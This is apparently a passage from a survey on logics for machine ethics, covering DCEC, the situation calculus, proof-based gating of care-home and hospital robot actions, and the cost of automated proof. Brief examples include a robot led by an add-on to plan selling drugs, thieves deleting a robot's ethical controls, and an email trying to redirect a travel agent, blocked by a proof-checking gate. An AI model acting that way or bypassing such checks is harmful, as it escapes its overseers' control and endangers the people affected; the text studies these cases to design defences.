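| B(a, t, φ) | a believes at t that φ |
| C(t, φ) | φ is common knowledge at t |
| S(a, b, t, φ) | a tells b at t that φ |
| D(a, t, φ) | a desires at t that φ |
| I(a, t, φ) | a intends at t that φ |
| O(a, t, φ, χ) | In circumstance φ, a ought at t to do χ |

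In DCEC, P stands for perception, and there is no operator for permission. An engineer can express weak permission by denying an obligation not to act, but strong permission would require extending the calculus. Vacura turned DCEC into a vocabulary for describing the actions of autonomous vehicles and other agents, and added separate classes for permission and prohibition.

The last argument of an obligation, χ, has the form happens(action(a*, α), t′) or its negation. The term a* is how the agent refers to itself, as a person does with "I". Because there are two times, t and t′, a robot can have a duty at seven to deliver at eight. Operators can also be nested. For example, K(robot, 9, B(nurse, 9, φ)) means that the robot knows at nine that the nurse believes φ.

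### From a believed duty to an intention

The meaning of these operators depends entirely on the rules for using them. The most important for a robot are these, where ⇒ separates premises from conclusion:

- **R_K:** K(a, t₁, Γ), Γ ⊢ φ, t₁ ≤ t₂ ⇒ K(a, t₂, φ). An agent knows whatever follows from what it knows, and never forgets it. A matching rule, R_B, covers belief.
- **R1 and R2:** It is common knowledge that perceiving φ implies knowing φ, and that knowing φ implies believing φ.
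- **R4:** K(a, t, φ) ⇒ φ. Whatever an agent knows is true.
- **R12:** S(s, h, t, φ) ⇒ B(h, t, B(s, t, φ)). If s tells h something, h believes that s believes it.
- **R14:** B(a, t, φ), B(a, t, O(a*, t, φ, χ)), O(a, t, φ, χ) ⇒ K(a, t, I(a*, t, χ)).

*Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* (Bringsjord and Giancola, 2019) gives R14 in full. Its premises are that the agent believes the circumstance holds, believes it has a duty in that circumstance, and actually has that duty. The conclusion is that the agent knows that it intends to do its duty.

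Suppose the care-home robot finds at nine o'clock that the dose is still in its tray. Let m be ¬holds(given, 9) and r be happens(action(robot*, report), 9).

1. P(robot, 9, m) (the robot perceives that the resident has not had her dose)
2. B(robot, 9, m) (from 1, by R1 and R2)
3. O(robot, 9, m, r) (the norm about missed doses)
4. B(robot, 9, O(robot*, 9, m, r)) (the robot believes that it has this duty)
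5. K(robot, 9, I(robot*, 9, r)) (from 2, 3 and 4, by R14)
6. I(robot*, 9, r) (from 5, by R4)

The robot intends to report, as the care home wanted. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use the same pattern in their trolley problems to derive an intention to save the two people on the track. Their formula for the duty to save them does not fit DCEC's grammar, because its content is that neither person is dead at any moment, which is a state of affairs, not an action.

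The first line of the care-home proof is risky because R1 and R4 imply that whatever a robot perceives is true, yet a nurse may have given the resident a dose from another tray. An engineer should enter camera or sensor output as a belief, which can be false. R14 still applies, because it requires only a belief that the circumstance holds. If the nurse tells the robot that she gave the dose, R12 implies only that the robot believes that she believes it. The engineer has to add a rule about whose statements the robot should believe.

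Under the R_B of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, beliefs are permanent, as knowledge is, so a robot that accepted her word would believe both that the resident had received her dose by nine and that she had not. Everything follows from this contradiction, so the robot would believe that every circumstance in its norm base held and would intend every action those norms required. Vacura describes a version of DCEC in which knowledge is permanent but beliefs can change.

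The 2019 fragment by Govindarajulu and colleagues has a simpler version of R14. If an agent believes φ, and believes that it ought to do ψ given φ, then ψ is one of its goals, whether or not it has that duty. If the manager cancelled the reporting norm yesterday but the robot's copy is out of date, R14 gives the robot no intention to report, but the simpler rule still makes reporting one of its goals. The simpler rule is more realistic, because a robot can consult only its own record of its duties.

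### Does the second place block the paradoxes?

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord state that their two-place O blocks the standard contradictions that arise from the one-place O. They give no proof, but readers can check the claim against the rules that mention O. In Bringsjord and Giancola's list, these are R14 and R15. R15 lets us replace a circumstance with an equivalent one. Neither rule derives an obligation with new content.

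The familiar contradictions about obligation therefore do not arise. A duty to deliver a letter does not imply a duty to deliver it or burn it, and the grammar does not allow "or" inside the content of a duty. A duty to wake a resident gently does not imply a duty to wake her. The nurse's and the daughter's instructions are consistent because there is no counterpart of axiom D. The care-home norms also remain consistent when a dose is missed.

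Nearly all of this comes from leaving out the rules of standard deontic logic. A one-place O with no rules would avoid the same contradictions. Åqvist's two-place operator has richer rules and still implies that the doctor ought not to cancel a dose. The second place in DCEC has the more modest role of keeping a duty together with its condition, so that R14 can compare the condition with the robot's beliefs.

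Leaving out these rules also has drawbacks. A robot that ought to bring medicine and water cannot infer that it ought to bring water. If the doctor cancels a dose, the robot intends both to deliver it, because of the general duty, and not to deliver it, unless the engineer has written the exception into the duty's circumstance. The calculus does not flag this conflict, whereas standard deontic logic would at least produce a contradiction that the engineer could notice.

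The RAIR Lab describes a robot that ought to help all injured soldiers and finds two but has only one health pack. The lab insists that the robot should not end up helping neither. The rules above give the robot an intention to help each soldier but no way to choose between them.

One rule in the slides also brings back a contradiction, by way of intention:

R13: I(a, t, happens(action(a*, α), t′)) ⇒ P(a, t, happens(action(a*, α), t))

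Suppose the robot ought to deliver the medicine now, believes that it ought to, and does not deliver it. R14 and R4 imply that it intends to deliver the medicine. If robot* refers to the robot, R13 then implies that it perceives itself delivering it. By R1 and R4, what it perceives is true, so it does deliver the medicine, contradicting the premise. These rules therefore cannot consistently represent this case, although standard deontic logic can represent a robot that breaks a single duty.

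The same slides define akrasia, or weakness of will, for robots. Roughly, an akratic agent believes it ought to do one thing, does something incompatible because it desires to, and later believes it should have done the first. If the duty is real and the robot believes the circumstance holds, R13 rules out akrasia. An engineer could drop R13, or weaken it so that the robot perceives only that it is trying to act.

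### Meaning without models

Unlike standard deontic logic, which explains O through ideal worlds, DCEC has no models for its modal operators. The RAIR Lab's *Cognitive Calculi* describes building a logic of this kind by adding operators for mental states to an ordinary logic, deleting the formal semantics and adding inference rules for the new operators. The rules for K then define what it means to know φ, an approach logicians call proof-theoretic semantics.

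Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2019), in *Toward proof-theoretic semantics for the deontic cognitive event calculus*, give two reasons for avoiding possible worlds except when handling necessity and possibility. They consider possible worlds an unrealistic account of how minds work, and they argue that knowledge requires a justification, which is hard to represent with worlds. They add that models do not remove the need for proof, because checking that "if p then q" is true in a model involves reasoning with another "if ... then", which nobody explains with a further model.

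The obvious objection to doing without models is that they are the usual way to show that a logic is consistent. If every rule preserves truth in a model, no proof from statements true in that model can end in a contradiction. A model can also show that a conclusion doesn't follow, by making the premises true and the conclusion false. Without models, an engineer can still search for a contradiction, but DCEC is undecidable, so finding none may only mean that the search was too short. Trying to build a model would probably have exposed the problem with R13.

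Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's slides offer a partial reply, for a fragment that contains only propositional logic and belief. A "structure" consists of a set of propositional formulas and a function that assigns a further structure to each agent. A propositional formula holds in a structure if it can be proved from the set. B(a, φ) holds if φ holds in the structure assigned to a. To find what the robot believes about the nurse's beliefs, one looks up the robot's structure and then the nurse's structure within it.

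They argue that the resolution rule preserves what holds in a structure. Their proof covers the cases where exactly one of a formula and its negation holds and where neither does. It omits the case where both hold, which arises if the set is contradictory, so the argument works only for consistent sets. The fragment also lacks obligation, intention, time and quantifiers, so the result does not rule out problems from rules such as R14. The complaint therefore still applies to the part of DCEC that matters most here.

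### Obligations in the situation calculus

The situation calculus is another first-order language for actions and change. A situation is a sequence of actions, starting from an initial situation S₀, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing a in s. Each fluent has a successor state axiom, a format due to Raymond Reiter, which gives the exact conditions under which it holds after an action:

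given(do(a, s)) ↔ (a = deliver ∨ given(s))

After an action, the resident has had her dose if the action was a delivery or she had already had it. The axiom also covers every action that leaves *given* unchanged, so the engineer does not have to list those actions. The frame problem is AI researchers' name for the difficulty of stating what stays the same.

Robert Demolombe and colleagues added obligation to this language in 2004. They ranked the alternatives to a situation by how ideal they are, and treated something as obligatory if it holds in all the most ideal ones. Actions can change what is permitted. For example, when a traffic light turns red, a car is no longer permitted to be in the junction. This approach stays close to standard deontic logic and shares its difficulty with violated duties.

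In *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus* (2020), Claßen and Delgrande apply conditional duties directly to actions. A rule δ ⇒ γ means that an agent committed to doing δ ought to do γ. δ and γ are expressions in GOLOG, a programming language that builds complex actions from simple ones. An action can have aspects, so "wake the resident gently" is a more specific version of "wake the resident".

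Suppose the rules are not to wake her and, if the robot wakes her, to do so gently. The method turns them into a ranking:

1. Find the actions that obey every rule. Here the robot must leave her asleep, so all actions that do not wake her get rank 0.
2. Keep only the rules whose conditions cannot arise while the robot obeys every rule. This leaves the rule about waking her gently.
3. Find the remaining actions that obey the rules still in force. Waking her gently gets rank 1.
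4. Repeat until no rules are left. Waking her roughly gets rank 2.

Claßen and Delgrande add conditionals for "before" and "after" to handle duties about successive actions, such as delivering and then reporting. Applied to the care home, their method ranks outcomes as follows, where lower is better: delivering without a report has rank 0, truthfully reporting a missed dose has rank 1, and missing the dose without reporting it has rank 2. The robot therefore correctly ought to report a missed dose. But a false report after a delivery also has rank 1, so it is ranked no worse than a true report after a missed dose. In their own version of Chisholm's example, someone who helps the neighbours unannounced ranks no better than someone who neither helps nor announces anything.

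Claßen and Delgrande count an action as obligatory only if it covers all of the best options and nothing else. This strict definition blocks Ross's paradox but also prevents the robot from splitting a duty into parts. Exceptions to rules cause problems, as they do in Åqvist's systems. If one rule forbids eating with one's hands and another requires it for pizza, the ranking implies that one ought not to eat pizza. They acknowledge this and attribute it to the ranking method, which logicians designed for reasoning about what is normal.

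So that an ordinary planner can use the ranking, they give each situation a number that grows with every bad action, and the planner keeps it as low as possible. They show how to do this for rules that do not mention changing facts. Adding ranks treats them as amounts and not only as an order, so waking two residents gently counts as exactly as bad as waking one roughly.

### Actions that create duties

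*Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2026) uses Demolombe's approach without the ranking. It adds a relation O(s′, s), meaning that s′ is an ideal alternative to s. A formula is obligatory in s if it holds in every ideal alternative to s. In the main example, unlocking a door creates a duty to have it locked. Locking it creates a duty to notify the manager, and notifying the manager ends that duty.

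A single successor state axiom for O covers actions that create duties, actions that end them and actions that do neither. Kalala and colleagues state a correctness theorem under which an obligation-producing action creates its obligation, which then persists until an action leaves its content true. A duty to keep the drugs cabinet locked does not fit this pattern, because it would end as soon as the cabinet was locked. The engineer would have to make every action that unlocks the cabinet create the duty again.

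Their regression theorem lets us answer a question about a later situation by rewriting it, one action at a time, until it concerns only S₀. Suppose the robot unlocks a door at time 10 and presses a button at time 20, and we want to know whether it then ought to have the door locked. Pressing the button neither creates nor ends this duty, so the question becomes whether the duty held just after the unlocking. The next step uses the fact that unlocking the door creates the duty, and produces a formula about S₀.

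According to the theorem, the original sentence follows from the whole theory if and only if the rewritten one follows from the description of S₀, the axioms that keep differently named actions distinct, and the constraints on which initial situations are ideal. The final proof therefore doesn't need the successor state axioms. Obligations still work as in standard deontic logic, so Ross's paradox remains. Kalala and colleagues leave contrary-to-duty obligations to future work.

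The relation O copies an earlier treatment of knowledge by Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque, in which an agent knows φ if φ holds in every situation the agent cannot rule out. This treatment counters the RAIR Lab's claim that all first-order encodings seem to fail. Moe may own the knife in the actual situation while someone else owns it in another situation the agent cannot rule out. Exchanging the two names is then invalid, and the proof about the killer fails at line 4. The lab's objection holds for encodings that treat what someone believes as a name, but not for those that quantify over situations.

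### What each logic can express

The table compares the versions described so far.

| | Standard deontic logic | Dyadic logic | Stit logic | DCEC | Situation calculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional duties | Only with the ordinary arrow | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with rules over GOLOG actions |
| The agent who must act | No | No | Yes | Yes | Assumes a single agent |
| Actions with names | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
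| Effects of events | No | No | Only as branching futures | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge and belief | No | No | Belief, in one version | Yes, including beliefs about beliefs | Knowledge, with an extra relation |
| Intention and desire | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Which violation is worse | No | Yes | Yes, from the values of histories | No | Yes, with a ranking |

DCEC can express the most about what agents think, but it cannot rank violations. A care-home robot needs to reason about beliefs and rank violations if two residents have fallen and it believes a nurse is on her way to one of them. An engineer could use DCEC to work out what the robot and the nurse believe, and a ranking to choose what the robot does. The engineer would then have to change rule R14, because it turns each duty into an intention before the ranking can compare the duties.

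## Proving that an action is allowed before the robot takes it

In proof-based checking, a robot may act only after a theorem prover has tested the action against the robot's norm base. Bringsjord and colleagues proposed this in 2006 because they wanted people to know before deployment that a robot would follow the ethical code its overseers had chosen, and to have the reasons in plain English.

### The 2006 method

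The overseers start by choosing the code. Bringsjord and colleagues favour no particular ethical theory and allow mixtures, such as a utilitarian approach to doses of painkillers and a duty-based one to mercy killing. Engineers then write three sets of formulas in the same logic:

- the code itself, including its rules for specific medical procedures
- an ontology, which contains general truths without ethical content, for example that "later than" is transitive
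- a description of the domain, such as the hospital's floor plan

The prover uses all three sets as premises when it tests an action.

A gate in front of the motors could block every action that lacks a proof. This would enforce the method's first condition, that robots take only permissible actions, but not its second, that they perform their obligatory ones. The gate can only block actions, so some other component has to start the obligatory ones.

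### Two robots in intensive care

The worked example is set in 2020, then the future. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support, who should gradually come off it as her strength returns. Robot R2 looks after a patient in fair condition whose extreme pain requires a very costly drug. The example considers two actions:

- *term*: R1 ends its patient's life support without human authorisation, to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists.
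- *delay*: R2 delays its patient's pain medication to save the hospital money.

The researchers write four candidate codes, J, J\*, O and O\*, in Horty's stit logic, where ⊙ means "ought to see to it that". (Here O is the name of a code, not the obligation operator.)

| Code | Duty of R1 | Duty of R2 |
|---|---|---|
| J | ⊙ term | None stated |
| J\* | ⊙ term | ⊙ delay |
| O | None stated | ⊙ ¬delay |
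| O\* | ⊙ ¬term | ⊙ ¬delay |

They grade the four possible outcomes with signs, where more exclamation marks mean a more extreme outcome:

| | R2 gives the drug on time | R2 delays it |
|---|---|---|
| R1 continues life support | +!! | − |
| R1 ends life support | −! | −!! |

The last premise concerns what the researchers call stringent obligations. If a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that P, then it sees to it that P. In symbols, this is ⊙⊙P → ΔP, where Δ means "sees to it that".

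The overseers then suppose each code in turn and query whether the best outcome, +!!, follows. For O\* the proof runs roughly like this:

1. O\* (supposition)
2. R1 ought to see to it that ¬term (from 1)
3. R2 ought to see to it that ¬delay (from 1, because O\* includes O)
4. R1 sees to it that ¬term, and R2 sees to it that ¬delay (from 2 and 3, by the premise about stringent obligations)
5. +!! (from 4, by the grading of outcomes)

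The other three queries fail. O contains no duty for R1, so R1 might end life support while R2 gives the drug on time. J requires R1 to end life support, and J\* leads to the worst outcome. Bringsjord and colleagues conclude that the overseers should put O\* in force. They implemented the example and explain how readers can repeat it with any standard first-order prover.

### What the four queries prove

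The move from "ought" to "does" in line 4 depends entirely on the premise about stringent obligations. In Horty's semantics, these are no different from ordinary obligations, although the researchers present them as more severe. What a robot ought to do at a given moment is the same on every history through that moment. So if R1 ought to continue life support, this obligation holds on every history in its optimal actions, and by Horty's definition R1 also ought to see to it that it ought to continue life support. Every obligation is therefore stringent, and the premise amounts to assuming that the robots do everything they ought to do.

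Bringsjord and colleagues liken the premise to a well-known theorem of modal logic, but it is not valid in Horty's semantics. Any situation in which a robot takes a worse action than another available to it is a countermodel. The premise is a claim about how these robots behave, so the four queries show what follows if the robots obey O\*, not whether they will.

The queries also compare codes, whereas the method was meant to provide a proof for each action. Such proofs are easy to find here without assuming obedience. Horty's logic excludes conflicting duties, so R2's duty to give the drug on time implies that R2 may do so. Under O\*, a gate would also stop R1 from ending life support, because this could not be proved permissible, but the gate would not make R2 fetch the drug.

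O\*'s win is unsurprising because the overseers graded the outcomes themselves and O\* forbids both actions that make them worse. The method would be more useful for a code with hundreds of rules, because nobody could work out its consequences just by reading it.

### Actions with good and bad effects

In intensive care, the codes rule on each action directly. Other actions have both good and bad effects, and a code may not settle whether the good ones justify them. The doctrine of double effect is a long-studied ethical principle for such cases. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord automated it in DCEC, partly because people's judgements followed it in experiments by Marc Hauser and colleagues, whatever ethical views the participants held. An action complies if it meets five conditions:

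1. It is not forbidden.
2. Its net benefit exceeds a threshold, γ.
3. The agent intends the good effects and none of the bad ones.
4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
5. If there are bad effects, the agent would rather not have to act at all.

The first condition is the permissive test whose printed formula has an extra negation sign. The fifth requires reasoning about what the agent would do in other circumstances. The researchers left it for future work, so the program checks only the first four.

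For the second condition, the program adds the values of the facts the action brings about and subtracts the values of the facts it ends, at every time step up to a chosen horizon. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest that a longer horizon makes the doctrine stricter, which is true of the conditions on intentions and means because there are more effects to check. But a longer horizon also makes the threshold, γ, easier to reach. If γ is 0.5, a net benefit of 0.1 per step fails over five steps and passes over six.

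The fourth condition needs a definition of "means". Suppose a harm f holds at one time and a benefit g holds later. The test has two steps:

1. Delete from the premises every formula that mentions a person or thing involved in f.
2. If the remaining premises prove that g does not hold, then f is a means to g. Otherwise, f is a side effect.

In ordinary logic, deleting premises never produces new conclusions, but it can here because the event calculus assumes that nothing happens beyond what the premises imply. The printed definition also mistakenly subtracts the reduced set of premises from the full set, which would keep only the formulas that mention those people and things. The prose makes clear that these formulas should be deleted.

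### Switching and pushing

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the program on two trolley problems. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for two people who cannot move out of its way. In the first, the agent can switch it to a second track, where it will kill a third person. In the second, the agent can push the third person in front of the trolley, which will stop it and kill him. Each death has a value of −1, everything else has a value of 0, and γ is 0.5. Both actions prevent two deaths and cause one, so both pass the second condition.

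Both also pass the third. The prover derives an intention to save the two people but none to kill the third person, even when the agent pushes him.

Only the fourth condition separates the two cases. If we delete every formula that mentions the third person, the switched trolley still runs down the second track and the two people live, so his death is a side effect and the program allows switching. In the pushing case, deleting those formulas leaves nothing to stop the trolley, so his death counts as a means and the program rejects pushing.

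| | Switching | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in the premises | 39 | 38 |
| Simulating events without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulating events with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Checking the fourth condition | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Verdict | Complies | Does not comply |

Checking the first and third conditions took another 0.57 seconds for the two cases together, which brings the total to about 4.2 seconds.

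The researchers call their definition of a means "far from perfect" and admit that it becomes less intuitive when the two effects involve the same object. Their example is hitting a window with a bat. The test deletes the window along with the bat, so no window can break.

This weakness would matter greatly in a care home, where the person who suffers a side effect is usually the person who benefits. Suppose an antibiotic makes a resident nauseous on Monday and cures her infection by Friday. To test whether the nausea is a means, the program deletes every formula that mentions her, and her cure can no longer be derived from the remaining premises. The nausea therefore counts as a means to the cure, and the robot is forbidden to give her the antibiotic. Even in the pushing case, the person's body stops the trolley, not his death, but the definition does not distinguish the two because the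 test deletes every formula that mentions him.

### Systems that do not reveal their intentions

Engineers can build a robot around this check or, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord propose, add it as a layer to an existing system, including a neural network. The existing system then has to expose what it intends and what is forbidden to it at every moment.

Their example shows that actions alone do not determine whether a robot complies with the doctrine. Two self-driving cars each have to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Only the other car complies, although both did the same thing in the same situation with the same utility function.

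One also cannot reliably infer intentions from utilities. Winning a million dollars has high utility for most people, but few intend to win it, because they know they probably won't. A classical planner meets the requirement fairly easily because someone gives it an explicit goal, but a system that only turns sensor readings into actions does not. An engineer could have such a system report its intentions, but the check would then depend on whether the reports were accurate.

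### The argument for proof over testing

Bringsjord and colleagues prefer proof because they think it is the best way to establish trust. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Before people let a robot make life-or-death decisions, they need to establish that they can trust its software.
2. There are only two ways to do this: running the software on test cases, or proving that it will behave as expected.
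3. Testing is unreliable, because software can succeed in every trial and still fail later.
4. A valid proof never leads from true premises to a false conclusion.
5. People should therefore rely on proof.

Bringsjord (2006) put the third step more bluntly in the slides for a talk, *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*: "Enumerative induction will get us killed." Bringsjord also called logic "our only hope" in the slides, while the paper allows that some other approach might succeed.

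The third step is correct for duties never to do something. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that examines even numbers one after another and opens a safe only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program never opens the safe if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true. Tests of up to a million steps found no violation but could not rule out a later one.

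But Pérez-Acle proves that no set of rules backed by checkable evidence of any kind, including proofs, can certify every safe program without also certifying some unsafe ones. Any sound set of rules n bits long fails to certify some safe program of about n bits. Duties to respond eventually are harder still, because neither compliance nor violation can always be confirmed. The second of the 2006 conditions includes such duties if they have no deadline.

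These limits are less serious for a care home than they sound. A duty to deliver medicine by a quarter past eight has a deadline, and Pérez-Acle shows that a time limit makes every requirement checkable, though for some programs the check takes about as long as running them to the limit. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, he found that the obstruction comes from programs designed to cause it and is not typical. A gatekeeper can also work without classifying every program, as long as it has a checkable list that contains everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. For example, the robot must always be able to prove that it may deliver the medicine, but it could manage without a proof that it may hum.

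The second step is the weakest. Proof complements testing, because engineers need tests to find out whether a proof's premises are true. The step also concerns proofs about software, whereas the 2006 method proves that actions are permissible. A robot could have a valid proof that it may give a patient a drug and still drop the syringe because of a bug in its arm controller. To rule out such a bug, engineers would have to verify the controller as well.

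### When the premises are false

The fourth step of the argument is true, but it guarantees nothing if a premise is false. The floor plan may be out of date, the sensor data may be wrong, or the overseers may have chosen a bad code. The prover will then derive a wrong verdict without making a logical error.

One reply is that people can audit the premises because they are written down. A pharmacist can object to a formula about doses without understanding the rest of the system. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) takes this further with PC2, a system for software agents that records how the parties handle each assumption behind a guarantee. The parties may prove an assumption from others, make someone responsible for it, reduce the risk by testing or monitoring, or accept the risk. In a care home, the pharmacist could take responsibility for the premise that the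 drawer marked "12" contains the medicine for room 12, and the robot could reduce the risk by scanning the label.

PC2 also makes the agent responsible for finding the proof, whereas Bringsjord writes in his slides that people must assist the prover "because machines are such dim reasoners". The agent has to supply a machine-checkable proof with each action it requests, and it can use an AI prover to find one. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct. For example, an email might instruct an agent arranging a family's trip to send a passport to an address that the contract does not approve. The Airlock can reject the request without recognising the email as an attack, because the agent cannot prove that sending the passport there respects the contract.

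Ciliberto and colleagues deal with two further ways in which premises can fail. First, a model may admit no outcome for an action, which makes "every possible outcome respects the contract" trivially true. They therefore also require a proof that at least one outcome is possible. Second, the world may change while the agent is looking for a proof, so the agent must show that its action will still be acceptable after a stated number of further control steps. A robot would need something similar. For example, after it proves that it may drive down an empty corridor, a resident may step out of her room before the robot sets off.

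Some checks called proofs show only that an action is consistent with a set of safety axioms, which is much weaker than proving that the action is allowed. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026), an agent states each action in a fixed format, and a solver checks whether the action and the axioms can be true together. If the system did not know whether a resident was standing behind a door, the solver would let a robot push it open because there might be nobody there. PC2 would require a proof that covers both possibilities.

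Another reply to the objection is that proofs provide explanations, which Bringsjord and colleagues want in ordinary English. If a robot does harm after a valid proof that its action was permissible, investigators know that the code is wrong or another premise was false, and the proof shows which premises it used. This is mostly useful after the harm. Beforehand, a clear explanation based on an outdated floor plan may only make people more confident in the wrong verdict.

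Neither reply deals with a robot that bypasses the check.

### Placing the check in the operating system

*Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2015) tells a story about a hospital robot in 2084 whose owner has installed an add-on called COLT to give it more empathy. A dying patient's daughter will probably become homeless after his death. The robot finds a recording of a television drama in which a teacher with cancer makes and sells methamphetamine to provide for his family, and COLT instructs the robot to do the same. In a second story, terrorists steal a military robot and delete its ethical controls, which they can do because the controls sit above the operating system.

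The researchers conclude that every robot's operating system should contain an "ethical substrate" between the sensors and motors below and the higher-level software above. The robot could take a planned action only if the substrate approved it, whichever program proposed it. Ideally, the substrate would also certify every change to the robot's software.

They simplify the hospital story to show why checking add-ons one at a time is not enough. The relevant information is spread across the robot:

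- COLT obliges the robot to take care of the patient's needs.
- A second module reports that the patient needs money and that the robot has no legal way to earn any.
- The robot's general knowledge implies that meeting this need means giving him money, and that without legal work it would have to sell drugs to get it. Selling drugs is illegal.
- The designers have forbidden illegal acts.

Each module passes when checked separately. The check on COLT leaves out the fact that the patient needs money, and neither check includes the designers' ban. When Govindarajulu and Bringsjord gave all the information to a theorem prover, it found an inconsistency. They say that the 2006 method, which Bringsjord helped develop, makes only local checks like these. After finding an inconsistency, the substrate could reject the new module or look for the smallest change that makes the whole set consistent.

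The example depends on how one encodes the ban. In standard deontic logic, a forbidden act that happens violates the ban but does not create a contradiction. The prover finds a contradiction only if the encoding assumes that forbidden acts never happen, or enters the patient's circumstances as axioms. Standard deontic logic makes every axiom obligatory, so the second encoding would make it obligatory that the patient needs money.

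At the time, the researchers had no access to the operating systems of medical or military robots. They had designed ethical layers for an existing robot platform, but the platform ran those layers only when a situation seemed ethically charged, so the design did not meet their own requirement. They also wanted to formally verify the substrate itself and warned that very few people were trained to do it. That shortage matters less now, since Ciliberto and colleagues report that language models find formal proofs at scale.

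A check in the operating system protects better against careless add-ons than against thieves, because anyone who has the robot and enough skill could install a different operating system. PC2 partly addresses this problem for software agents by having both parties verify exactly which software the Airlock is running before they sign the contract. A care home could verify its robot's software the same way each morning, but that would not help if the robot had already been stolen.

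## Provers and rule engines, and how fast they are

A check between a robot's planner and its motors is useful only if it finishes before the robot has to act. How long it takes depends largely on what the norm language can express. The care-home norms about delivering and reporting need only letters such as d and r, so a program can try every combination of true and false to test whether a conclusion follows. At a billion combinations per second, this takes about a second for 30 letters, 13 days for 50 and more than 36 years for 60. SAT solvers skip most combinations and are often fast, but no known method is fast for every input.

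### What a language costs

Propositional logic is at least decidable, since the search always ends. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved independently in 1936 that first-order logic is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine, for every formula, whether it is valid. A program can find a proof of any valid formula by going through all possible proofs in order, but it may run forever if the formula is not valid, so logicians call first-order logic semi-decidable. Second-order logic, which can also express "there is some property that...", is not even semi-decidable.

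This means that any time limit an engineer can calculate for a robot's proof search will be too short for some norm bases, and the robot will miss proofs that exist. If the limit were always long enough, a program could search until it expired and then answer "no", which would make the logic decidable. Even in a decidable logic, a search could take 36 years, which is too long for a robot that must give a dose at eight o'clock.

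*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) collects results on how hard moral reasoning is in the worst case. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if it can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square. For NP-complete problems, a proposed solution is quick to check, but every known method of finding one can take exponential time. PSPACE-complete problems are probably harder still, and EXPTIME-complete problems provably need exponential time.

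| Language | Worst case |
|---|---|
| Defeasible logic of Governatori and colleagues | Polynomial time |
| Propositional logic | NP-complete |
| Input/output logic | At least as hard as propositional logic, and harder for some questions |
| K, T and S4, modal logics related to standard deontic logic | PSPACE-complete |
| Modal logic with several agents and common knowledge | EXPTIME-complete |
| A fragment of stit logic | Undecidable |
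| First-order logic | Undecidable |

Murakami axiomatised a decidable version of Horty's stit logic, so the stit entry depends on which operators the language includes. The logic in the first row is fast because it restricts its rules to a very simple language.

Stenseke also finds that most problems in predicting consequences, anticipating other agents and learning are intractable, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. That seems right for a machine that must answer every possible question optimally. But a care home has one norm base, and most of the questions that arise there may be easy even if the worst case is intractable, so an engineer has to measure how long they take to answer.

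The Rensselaer researchers behind DCEC accept undecidability and rely on time limits. *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception* describes a "stopwatch" that cuts off any search that takes too long, and reports that none of its three case studies came close to the limit. The researchers also doubt that more expressive languages are always slower. Kurt Gödel proved that some statements have vastly shorter proofs in second-order logic than in first-order logic. But a short proof helps a robot only if its prover finds it, and the theorem doesn't show how to find it. The developers also chose the three case studies themselves, so the results are weak evidence of how long the slowest queries to a norm base will take.

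### Three ways to automate a modal calculus

DCEC adds operators to first-order logic, so it makes sense to reuse existing fast first-order provers. Govindarajulu and colleagues describe two straightforward ways to do this and reject both.

One method is to treat the operators as ordinary predicates. This is the fastest, but it allows the faulty proof about Moe and his knife.

The other approach is to encode the whole proof system in first-order logic, so that formulas become objects. For example, d → r might become the term if(d, r), and modus ponens an axiom: for all x and y, if x is proved and if(x, y) is proved, then y is proved. This is accurate but can be slow, because the prover's built-in methods for handling "if" do not apply to the term if(d, r), so the prover has to work through each step using the axioms.

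Their own program, ShadowProver, switches between a first-order prover and the modal rules. It works as follows:

1. Replace every formula that begins with a modal operator with a single letter, its "shadow". The same formula always gets the same letter, and different formulas get different letters.
2. Give the result to a first-order prover. If it finds a proof, stop.
3. If not, go back to the original premises and add what follows from them by the modal rules.
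4. Reason inside the operators as well, for example by working out what follows from the robot's beliefs.
5. If steps 3 and 4 have added nothing new, report failure. Otherwise, return to step 1.

Suppose we want to know whether the care-home robot will call the nurses' station (*call*). B stands for belief, O for obligation and G for having a goal, and times are left out. The premises are:

1. B(robot, full): the robot believes that the medicine tray is still full.
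2. B(robot, full → missed): it believes that if the tray is full, the resident missed her dose.
3. B(robot, O(robot, missed, report)): it believes that it ought to report a missed dose.
4. G(robot, report) → call: if reporting is one of its goals, it calls.

The four modal formulas get the shadows s₁ to s₄.

| Round | Premises for the first-order prover | Proof of *call*? | Added afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
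| 1 | s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄ → call | No | B(robot, missed), by reasoning inside the robot's beliefs |
| 2 | The same, and s₅ for the new belief | No | G(robot, report), by the rule that turns believed duties into goals |
| 3 | The same, and s₄ for the new goal | Yes, by modus ponens | |

Shadowing blocks the proof about Moe because it replaces "a knows that the knife's owner is the killer" and "a knows that Moe is the killer" with different propositional letters. Even if the prover has the fact that Moe owns the knife, it cannot substitute "Moe" for "the knife's owner" inside a letter.

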